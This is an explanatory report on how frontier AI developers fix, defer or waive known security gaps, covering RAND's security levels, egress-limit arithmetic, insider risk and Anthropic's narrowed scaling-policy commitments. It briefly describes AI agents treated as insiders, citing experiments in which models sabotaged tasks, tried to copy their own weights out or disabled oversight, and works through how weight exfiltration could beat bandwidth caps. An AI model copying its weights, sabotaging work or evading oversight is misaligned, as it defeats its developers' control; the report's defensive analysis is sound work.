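# How frontier AI developers close, postpone or waive fixes for known security weaknesses

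## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as a known gap

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. They hold files and know-how that a rival, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would gain a good deal by stealing. Like security teams everywhere, theirs know of weaknesses they have not yet fixed. Some take only an afternoon to fix, but others stay open for months or years because the fix costs money or slows researchers down, or because someone with the authority to decide says it can wait.

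Whether waiting is reasonable depends on what a thief could take in the meantime, and on which thief.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

A large language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

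*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, shows how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have long since overtaken both, but someone who steals a model's weights still avoids the cost of training it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, though RAND's researchers thought a thief might work this out from the weights themselves.

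A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. Once a copy is on a machine outside its control, the developer cannot delete it, add safeguards to it, monitor how people use it or cut off their access. Fixing the weakness after a theft protects later models but not the stolen one. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably a second, citing a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024.

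Developers also guard what they know about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data and a cheaper way of running the finished model. One insight may exist at the same time in code on a laptop, a design document, a slide for executives and the memory of the engineer who thought of it. A company cannot confine insights to a few locked-down servers, as it can with weights, because people have to use and discuss insights to do their work.

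The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them is slow and leaves traces. Insights lack this "size defense", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it. Experts at their workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak something as important as the attention mechanism, the design idea behind today's language models. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight gives nothing until somebody with enough computing power, data and engineering talent uses it. After that, it can improve every model they train.

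### Insiders, human and otherwise

An insider is anyone who acts with access that the company has granted. Some insiders are traitors. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for well over a decade; her recruiters had found her through her objections to US policy in Central America. RAND uses her case to argue that recruiters can fit their story to the person. They need not say whom they work for, and they may tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the theft will slow it down. An intelligence service can also train a candidate for years before he applies for the job.

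Other insiders cause harm without choosing to betray anyone. A coerced employee may hand over files because someone has threatened her family, or has threatened to reveal a small improper favour she once did for them. A careless employee may leave a password in a shared document or set the wrong permissions on a storage system. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. An attacker may also use an employee's account without the employee knowing. Because the login is valid, RAND expects protections against insiders to work against account thieves too.

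Companies now also have to protect against AI agents. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks in many steps, for instance by editing code or running commands, with permissions that somebody has given it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue for treating such systems as insiders. They write about US government agencies, but their argument applies to companies too. The official American definition of insider risk requires authorised access and harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", but not a motive. Agents have authorised access, and Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or tried to disable oversight. They add that agents can also do harm through plain mistakes. They concede that a model's conduct in adversarial tests does not settle how it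 will behave at work, but a harmful mistake made with real permissions is enough to meet the definition.

They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, which seems too strong. An ordinary insider programme partly relies on deterring employees with the threat of prosecution for theft, and nobody can prosecute an agent. On the other hand, a company can record every command an agent issues, but it could hardly record all of its staff's conversations.

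### The five Security Levels

No company can defend equally well against an amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence service, so RAND sorted attackers into five grades of capability and defined a Security Level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
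| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets that such a state cares about most |

Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, and RAND notes that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system that stops at SL2.

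Each RAND security level is a claim about which attackers a system can thwart. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for its level, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this at SL5. It also lists measures for each level, which it presents as estimates of the minimum and says are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

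In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not be reached with what existed at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn SL5 into a standard for data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide a parallel scale for research secrets, so a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets.

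### The main controls

A control is a technical or organisational protection. The most obvious one is to let fewer people access the weights, and for less time. Standing access does not expire, so an engineer who needed to read the weights once in March can still read them in November, and so can anyone who steals her account. The alternative is to grant access for one task and then let it lapse. Many researchers never need the weights themselves, because they can send text to the model and receive text back through an interface that does not reveal them.

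Two-person approval means that a sensitive action, such as copying the weights to a new data centre or changing the code that protects them, goes ahead only after a second person agrees to it. This prevents one bribed or impersonated employee from doing it alone. RAND worries mostly that people could bypass the approval, which is possible if the software has an option to force a change through or if engineers can open the files directly without using the approved tool.

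Logging records who did what, and when. It doesn't stop a theft in progress, and it helps only if the thief cannot edit the record and somebody reads it. An insider-threat programme includes background checks, repeated screening of people with sensitive access, training in how recruiters approach employees, and an easy way to report concerns. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a decent argument for a reporting channel, though in the other 60 percent or so of cases there would have been nothing to report.

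Egress control limits what data may leave a system, and how fast. It suits model weights unusually well because they are so large. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* singles it out from more than 100 controls as the one more specific to protecting weights.

### What an egress limit buys

Suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. The figures here are illustrative and describe no particular company. If data can leave at 10 megabytes a second, the theft takes

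2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

A thief who starts on Friday evening would finish early Monday morning. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying the same file would take about 231 days.

The limit gives the developer time to detect the theft, but someone still has to notice the steady outflow and be able to cut it off. If nobody is watching, the limit only delays the loss by seven and a half months.

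The theft could take less than 231 days, because a thief need not copy the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16, the copy shrinks to half a terabyte and the time to 58 days. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, which would cut the time further, to about two weeks. RAND therefore advised developers to set their limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller. The limit also has to cover all routes combined, because twenty connections at 100 kilobytes a second each would move the full 2 terabytes in under twelve days.

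An egress limit does not prevent some kinds of theft. A person can carry out a disk. A second copy of the weights may sit on a server that nobody thought to limit, or an administrator may have the power to raise the cap. The limit also does not protect insights, since a 50-kilobyte description of a training method leaves in half a second at the slower rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore lists egress limits alongside strong identity checks and rapid withdrawal of access. It also suggests that every message leaving a server that runs the model should match an incoming request.

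The limit on outgoing data also applies to the answers a developer sends its customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this. Some thought rate limits very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and damaging. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reduce the effect on customers. Having a model rewrite its answer concisely and then compressing the result cut the text to roughly 3 percent of its original size. In principle, a developer could then set a tighter cap and still deliver its customers' answers.

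### From discovery to repair

A known gap is a security weakness that someone inside or outside the company has identified but nobody has shown to be fixed. Even if a patch exists, the weakness remains a known gap until someone has checked that the patch is in place and works.

In an invented example, a developer caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold its weights, and an engineer notices that the nightly backup uses a separate connection with no cap. The gap counts as found on day 0, when she reports it. It is confirmed on day 10, when the security team sends a large harmless file over that connection and the file goes through. It has an owner on day 14, when a manager assigns it to the storage team. By day 24 the team has written the patch, the change that closes the gap. Installing the patch interrupts training runs, so it is not fully deployed until day 80, when the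 last machines receive it. On day 95 someone retests the fix by repeating the original test, and the gap is closed because the transfer now slows to the permitted rate.

A repair time means little unless its start and end events are stated. The company could truthfully report 14 days, counting from confirmation to patch. Remediation, meaning the whole repair from confirmation to a deployed and retested fix, took 85 days. The route stayed open for 80 days after the engineer's report, plus however long it had existed before she noticed it.

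Delays seem especially likely between the patch and its deployment, at least in the cases RAND collected from general computing. The intruders who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a patch had existed for more than two years. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, became public in 2014 and stayed exploitable on many systems long after a patch was available. When researchers showed how to open Onity's hotel locks, the fix required new hardware in every lock, and for months the company refused to pay for the circuit boards. Retesting also matters because some patches fix only part of the flaw, and attackers use what remains. RAND chose these examples because attacks had succeeded or researchers had shown that they could, so they can't be used to estimate how often repairs go well.

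Many gaps at an AI developer are not software bugs. If too many people have standing access to the model weights, for example, a software patch won't fix the problem. A manager has to decide whose permissions to remove, and the retest is to try those accounts and confirm that they can no longer reach the weights.

### Leaving a gap open on purpose

Suppose a company's written rules require two-person approval for every reading of the weights from 1 July, but in June the company is not ready to comply. It has several options, which differ in what they leave exposed.

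A developer can grant a waiver, which exempts certain people, systems or cases from a control. For example, it might exempt the engineers who deal with outages at night. That can be sound if the waiver names the people, expires on a set date and accepts a smaller risk than a long outage would bring. It is a poor idea if those engineers also have the widest access, because attackers want their accounts most.

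A deferral moves the due date, here perhaps to 1 October, and leaves everyone bound by the rule. This makes sense when the technology does not work yet. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while the processor is using it. In mid-2024 it was not ready for production on AI chips, so the SL4 list includes it "when available". But a deferral that is renewed every quarter is hard to distinguish from a waiver for the whole company.

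Narrowing means rewriting a requirement so that it covers less, such as only the newest model's weights. Sometimes the old wording was too broad. Securing particular copies of a model has no value once the company has published it for anyone to download, as RAND observes, so a rule that covers them wastes effort. But narrowing is also the hardest of these decisions to see from outside, because no deadline slips and nobody holds an exemption. The company can meet its new rule while the older weights remain as exposed as they were, and an outsider will learn of the change only by comparing the old text with the new.

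A compensating control is a substitute protection used while the required one is missing, and it can accompany a waiver or a deferral. For example, the company might have a security officer review the log of every read of the weights the next morning. The substitute has to work against the same attack. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defence against another, so better locks on the data centre would not stop a bribed engineer with a valid login. The morning review does address him, but only after he has had all night to copy the weights. In twelve hours he could copy out about a fifth of a 2-terabyte file at 10 megabytes a second, or about 0.2 percent of it at 100 kilobytes a second.

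## What experts advised, and how long they said it would take

Judging whether a fix is late requires knowing when the developer learned of the weakness and how long the fix should have taken. Expert recommendations give rough answers to both for the industry as a whole, but they rarely name companies, so they can't show which ones did the work.

### RAND's priorities of May 2024

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in senior security posts. The others included government security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND's account of the companies' weaknesses therefore came partly from people who worked there.

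The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from tricking an employee out of a password to a military takeover. Attackers had already used the vast majority against real systems. The experts helped score each attack from 1 to 5 for each of the five grades of attacker. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. In its press release, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of success and the best-resourced state more than 80 percent.

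RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. If an attack scored above 1 for crime syndicates but not for weaker attackers, the defence against it went into SL3. The scores are less exact than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore settled on what it called a "center of mass" of opinion.

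From this work RAND drew a short list of urgent measures. Most of them belong to SL3, the first level that protects against insiders.

| Priority measure | RAND's level |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | SL2 |
| Let fewer people access the weights | SL3 |
| Make the software that reads the weights resistant to copying | SL3 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | SL3 |
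| Build several layers of defence, in case one fails | SL3 |
| Hire outsiders to attack the company as a real thief would (red-teaming) | SL3 |
| Use confidential computing, which protects data while the processor is using it | SL4 |

These are the seven measures in the press release. The summary of RAND (2024) lists an eighth, a security plan focused on theft of the weights. According to the press release, none of the measures was widely in place and all were feasible within a year. The summary says that "most" were feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority, and that companies had not yet implemented them "comprehensively". The difference matters for judging delay, because a developer that had moved nearly all its weights to monitored servers but missed one old copy would not have implemented the measure comprehensively, even though it had made substantial progress.

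The summary's version is the fairer standard for judging companies. RAND described confidential computing as harder than the other six measures and not ready for production in mid-2024, so a one-year deadline for it was doubtful from the start. Mid-2025 is a reasonable deadline for the other six if the company started at once.

### A full set of controls for SL3

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed them so an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

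RAND adapted the security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework addresses 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible. That is close to the 30 suggested by the 2024 scores, under which eight of the original 38 attacks were feasible only for state-level attackers.

Many entries in the NIST catalogue leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. The one on two-person approval, for instance, tells an organisation to enforce it for certain "privileged commands and/or other actions" of its choosing. One developer might list every operation that copies or moves the weights and another only the deletion of backups, yet both could report that they had the control. Anyone adapting the catalogue has to decide how many of these choices to leave to the company. In the draft SL5 standard, for example, Thiergart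 and colleagues require at least one of the most heavily vetted employees to take part in approving operations on the weights.

To protect against insiders, RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 lets authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and someone to review them by hand in addition to automatic alarms. The outside testers have to try the attack from an insider's position. The NIST catalogue's measures against insiders include screening people before they get access, making them re-sign access agreements, and setting up a team from several departments to handle insider incidents.

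The companies' own industry body recommends much the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws on published material from its member firms and on discussions with their security experts. It has five recommendations on insiders:

- give people the least access they need, and require two or more administrators for critical tasks
- keep accurate records of credentials and permissions
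- monitor user behaviour for anomalies
- label sensitive information
- train staff to recognise insider threats

The Forum sets no deadlines and says its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation. It presents the brief as both a description of current practice and advice, so a reader can't tell whether a given member already requires two administrators or only thinks it should. The brief does show that the industry accepts the substance of the advice, at least in writing.

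Research secrets need a wider effort because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal them. Participants in their study rated the human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs, since an employee who talks too freely at a conference can reveal a secret without any hacking. The researchers thought companies could likely begin immediately on insider-threat programmes, formal classification of secrets and separated networks. They also suggested that most frontier developers might already be taking the more basic measures, but they did not inspect any developers to check.

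### Why the hardest protections take years

RAND was much less optimistic in 2024 about defending against the most capable states. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and it was unsure whether anyone would start without outside encouragement. These measures included physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

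The SL5 standard, a first draft from March 2026, covers only the work that has to start well in advance. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That is realistic only if the slow work is already done when they decide. The standard is meant to protect against attacks on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

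Construction is slow because much of the protection has to be built into the structure. The draft borrows from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and shielding has to stop radio signals from escaping. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre. It may also have to change how it trains models, because the draft caps how much data can leave each protected enclave over the network and requires anything larger to travel on encrypted disks. That might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

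The draft calls for AI chips that keep the weights secret even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers have to build in this protection before they send a design to the factory, so developers have to tell them their requirements years before delivery. Current products don't meet this standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some of these protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't count physical attacks among the threats they defend against.

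Staffing takes time because a company has to vet people before they can work in these rooms. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two levels the employer also interviews the candidates and their references. But a private employer can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. The draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies would need classified contracts or a new law. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme that would cover staff and buildings as well as hardware and software.

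The target of 2028 or 2029 is therefore a goal rather than a forecast. Besides vetting, the draft depends on a reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in training data. Nobody has yet found one, so a company could order the right building and chips this year and still lack a detection method.

### Do the dates show that developers ignored the advice?

| Advice | Protections | Time the experts gave | Ready by, if work began at once |
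|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2024 | Priority measures | About a year for most | Mid-2025 |
| RAND, May 2024 | Defences against the most capable states | Perhaps five years | 2029 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Slowest parts of SL5 | Two to three years, then up to six months to switch on | 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND, August 2026 | 262 controls for SL3 | Six to twelve months | February to August 2027 |

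In 2024, RAND told developers that most of the urgent work would take about a year (first row). Two years later, it published a plan for SL3 that would take up to another year (last row). These estimates don't necessarily mean that developers did nothing in between.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the dates. A company could have finished every priority measure by mid-2025 and still had much of SL3 left to do, such as keeping an inventory of all its software or sweeping its premises for unauthorised devices. RAND's estimate of six to twelve months is for an organisation that adopts the framework, and doesn't show how many of the 262 controls any developer already has. RAND also had a reason to write the framework even if everyone had followed its earlier advice, because it never meant the 2024 benchmarks to be a complete standard. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 and mean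 different things by it.

Some of the companies' security chiefs had heard the advice because they helped to shape it. RAND thanked Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina for their contributions in 2024. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues also thanked both men, listing Clinton as Anthropic's deputy security chief and Bolina as the former security chief of Google DeepMind, along with OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey. These acknowledgements don't mean that the three agreed with all the recommendations, or that their employers gave them the money and authority to carry them out.

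To show that a company followed or skipped a measure, one would need its own records from the start and end of the period, such as how many people could read the weights in May 2024 and how many could a year later. RAND published no such figures for any company.

### Estimates of where developers stand

Outsiders have tried to estimate developers' security levels. In *Security*, a talk dated exactly one year after RAND's press release, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at "just finishing SL2" and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and some were much lower, but noted that the companies' levels are not public and gave this as her personal estimate. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she has unusually good contacts at these companies but also a cause to promote.

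If Thiergart was right, most developers had not finished SL3, which includes five of the seven priorities, by the end of RAND's one-year timeline. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. This is more worrying because RAND's SL2 benchmark already confines weights to servers, and RAND's press release listed moving all copies to a few monitored systems first. Thiergart didn't name any company or model, though, and a small experimental model on a laptop matters far less than a flagship model.

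About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) judged frontier companies to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3. A footnote credits Anthropic with some progress on SL4. The company allowed only approved programs to run, and it limited outgoing bandwidth in the network, though SL4 requires that limit to be in hardware. The paper also cited several security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 as evidence of a "low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with SL3.

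The two estimates come from different people, and neither explains how it derived a level from the evidence, so the rise of about one level in a year that they suggest may or may not be real. A single label for a company can also mislead, because RAND's levels are cumulative. A developer with several SL4 measures has, strictly speaking, not reached SL2 if a forgotten copy of its weights is on a laptop.

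### Paperwork and lost research time

Security levels can reward a company for completing a checklist rather than preventing theft. RAND acknowledged this risk in 2024, saying that a framework that is too prescriptive can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. But it argued that letting each organisation set its own requirements is worse when a theft would harm the public as well as the company, because organisations can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. RAND therefore offered its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams to adapt, and included red-teaming, which tests whether the defences work.

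That is a good answer for the 2024 report but a weaker one for a framework of 262 controls, because a longer and more official list is easier to tick off without much thought, especially where the company fills in the blanks itself. A separate RAND study examines how compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care handle enforcement.

The other complaint is that strict security slows research. On this point, RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND replied that better software would ease the conflict considerably, since most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to its weights.

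At the higher levels the conflict is harder to avoid. Thiergart herself said in her 2025 talk that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. The SL5 draft restricts the strictest rules to small enclaves to reduce the harm to productivity. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers can run experimental code that has not passed full human review, as long as they confine it. Inside an enclave, they have to test and sign every piece of code before it runs, which would burden anyone who studies the weights directly and wants to try things out as they go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect an even sharper conflict over research secrets, because those restrictions apply to conversations, travel and documents.

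*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies will not act on proposals that ignore how security measures slow research, and recommends asking staff what they would accept. That seems sensible for SL4 and SL5. But slower research is a much weaker excuse for delaying most of RAND's 2024 priorities. Red-teaming and an insider-threat programme cost money but take little of researchers' time, and a developer can delete stray copies of the weights without slowing anyone who has a good reason to use them.

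## Security commitments that developers narrowed or postponed

Some developers have published security rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which protections a model needs as it becomes more capable, is the easiest to trace because the company keeps old versions online and logs the changes. Its version history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

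Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which differ from RAND's Security Levels. It designed ASL-2 security, the baseline, to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should leave the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. ASL-4 security was for still more capable models and would protect them against states.

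Anthropic had already narrowed its promises once, in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the revised policy, points out that the original aimed at "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself to outside machines. The new policy dealt only with security against theft. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because the company thought three months led to rushed work.

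### Which employees ASL-3 covered

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, required ASL-3 security to stop attackers including employees, criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote on insider threats in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new text covers only "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes anyone who has lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

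| Who takes the weights | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| An employee who has such access or can request it, acting alone or for criminals | Covered, under the promise to deal with "most" insider risk | Excluded |
| An employee working for a foreign state | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |

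The company classifies insiders as "sophisticated" based on their access permissions, not their skill. A junior researcher who can request an hour's access to the relevant server therefore counts as sophisticated even if she has little hacking skill, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic.

Excluding state-compromised insiders changed little, because both versions of Anthropic's security commitment left out state programmes that target the company by compromising an insider. The revision newly excluded employees with access who might act for themselves, for a criminal gang or for a rival company. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as crime syndicates. In its version history, Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision".

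The new footnote is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the standard. ASL-3 still lists corporate spies among the attackers it covers, and an obvious way for them to get the weights is to bribe a researcher who has access. Anthropic did not explain whether ASL-3 would cover such a theft as an attack by corporate spies or exclude it as an attack by a sophisticated insider.

### The objections and Anthropic's reasons

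Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected publicly the day after the release, accusing Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He wanted to know how many employees the exclusion covered, since Anthropic had not explained which systems "process" weights. He thought the excluded group might be a large share of the technical staff if these include every system on which staff can do more than send a model text through a locked-down interface. Other critics asked whether the exclusion also covered people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

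Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could stop organised criminals without protecting against these employees, because criminals often get in by taking over somebody's account. A company can make a stolen password useless by also requiring a physical key. But malware on an engineer's laptop can act after she has logged in, and its actions will then look much like hers.

The change also weakens accountability. Security-minded employees can test their company's defences by working out how they would steal the weights themselves. Under the old standard, an engineer who found an easy way could complain that the company was not meeting its own policy. Greenblatt pointed out that this complaint is harder to make under the new standard.

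Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that the employees who might be capable of stealing the model were too few to affect the risk significantly. For models that automate research, it was mainly concerned that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

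The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since a jailbreak can spread online without anybody breaking into a data centre. The argument that few people could steal the weights is weaker, because a single thief who posts them online gives everyone a copy without safeguards. Greenblatt similarly argued that people might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread widely.

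The argument that theft hardly matters for models that automate research seems inconsistent with Anthropic's decision to require ASL-3 security for them, because that standard is about theft. Greenblatt thought theft did matter, since a careless or hostile developer could use the stolen model to speed up its own work. ASL-3 also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold. For AI research, that threshold was a model that could produce two years' worth of progress in one year.

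The timing raised the question of whether Anthropic had been violating its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 protections as soon as the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and a company that already met the old standard would have had less reason to change it. Greenblatt suggested innocent explanations: Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 only in the last eight days. In the change log, Anthropic explained why it thought a lower standard was acceptable, but not what prompted the change, so the question remains open. Greenblatt did not claim to have found a violation. He thought the immediate danger was modest and that other developers had made worse security commitments.

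### The controls Anthropic did activate

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security in place when Opus 4 came out. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. These rules apply to the same people that version 2.2 had just excluded, so Anthropic was still restricting their access although it no longer promised that the restrictions would be enough.

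Anthropic had already planned some of these measures. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included removing persistent, high-privilege access to model weights, simulating insider attacks and sweeping its premises for surveillance devices. It had discussed two-party approval publicly as early as July 2023, 22 months before the ASL-3 report. However, the report refers to "continued use" of two-party control, so at least part of it was already in place and the 22 months should not be read as the time taken to make the fix.

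Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough "over time". It had 5.2 percent of its employees working on security and related areas, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the policy anticipated. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements.

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better tracking of whether exceptions were resolved on time. Some exceptions were therefore in place when ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic did not disclose how many there were, whom they covered or when they would expire.

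### When missing safeguards require a pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy set out what the company would do if a model lacked the ASL-3 security it needed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a substitute measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. They had to share the plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

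GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had promised since the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. However, the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

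Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the way out the normal rule. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one:

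- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

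Many plausible situations fall under neither promise, such as when two rivals are close behind and one of them has poor security. Both promises also depend on what is happening inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to judge this. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't oblige it to do anything.

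Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The strength of this argument for weaker security depends on what a thief could steal from other companies. If a competitor's equally capable model is easy to steal, better protection for Anthropic's model prevents less harm. The argument fails if Anthropic's model is clearly the best, because a thief couldn't steal an equally good one elsewhere. Version 3.0 reflects this, at least for highly capable models, by keeping the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead.

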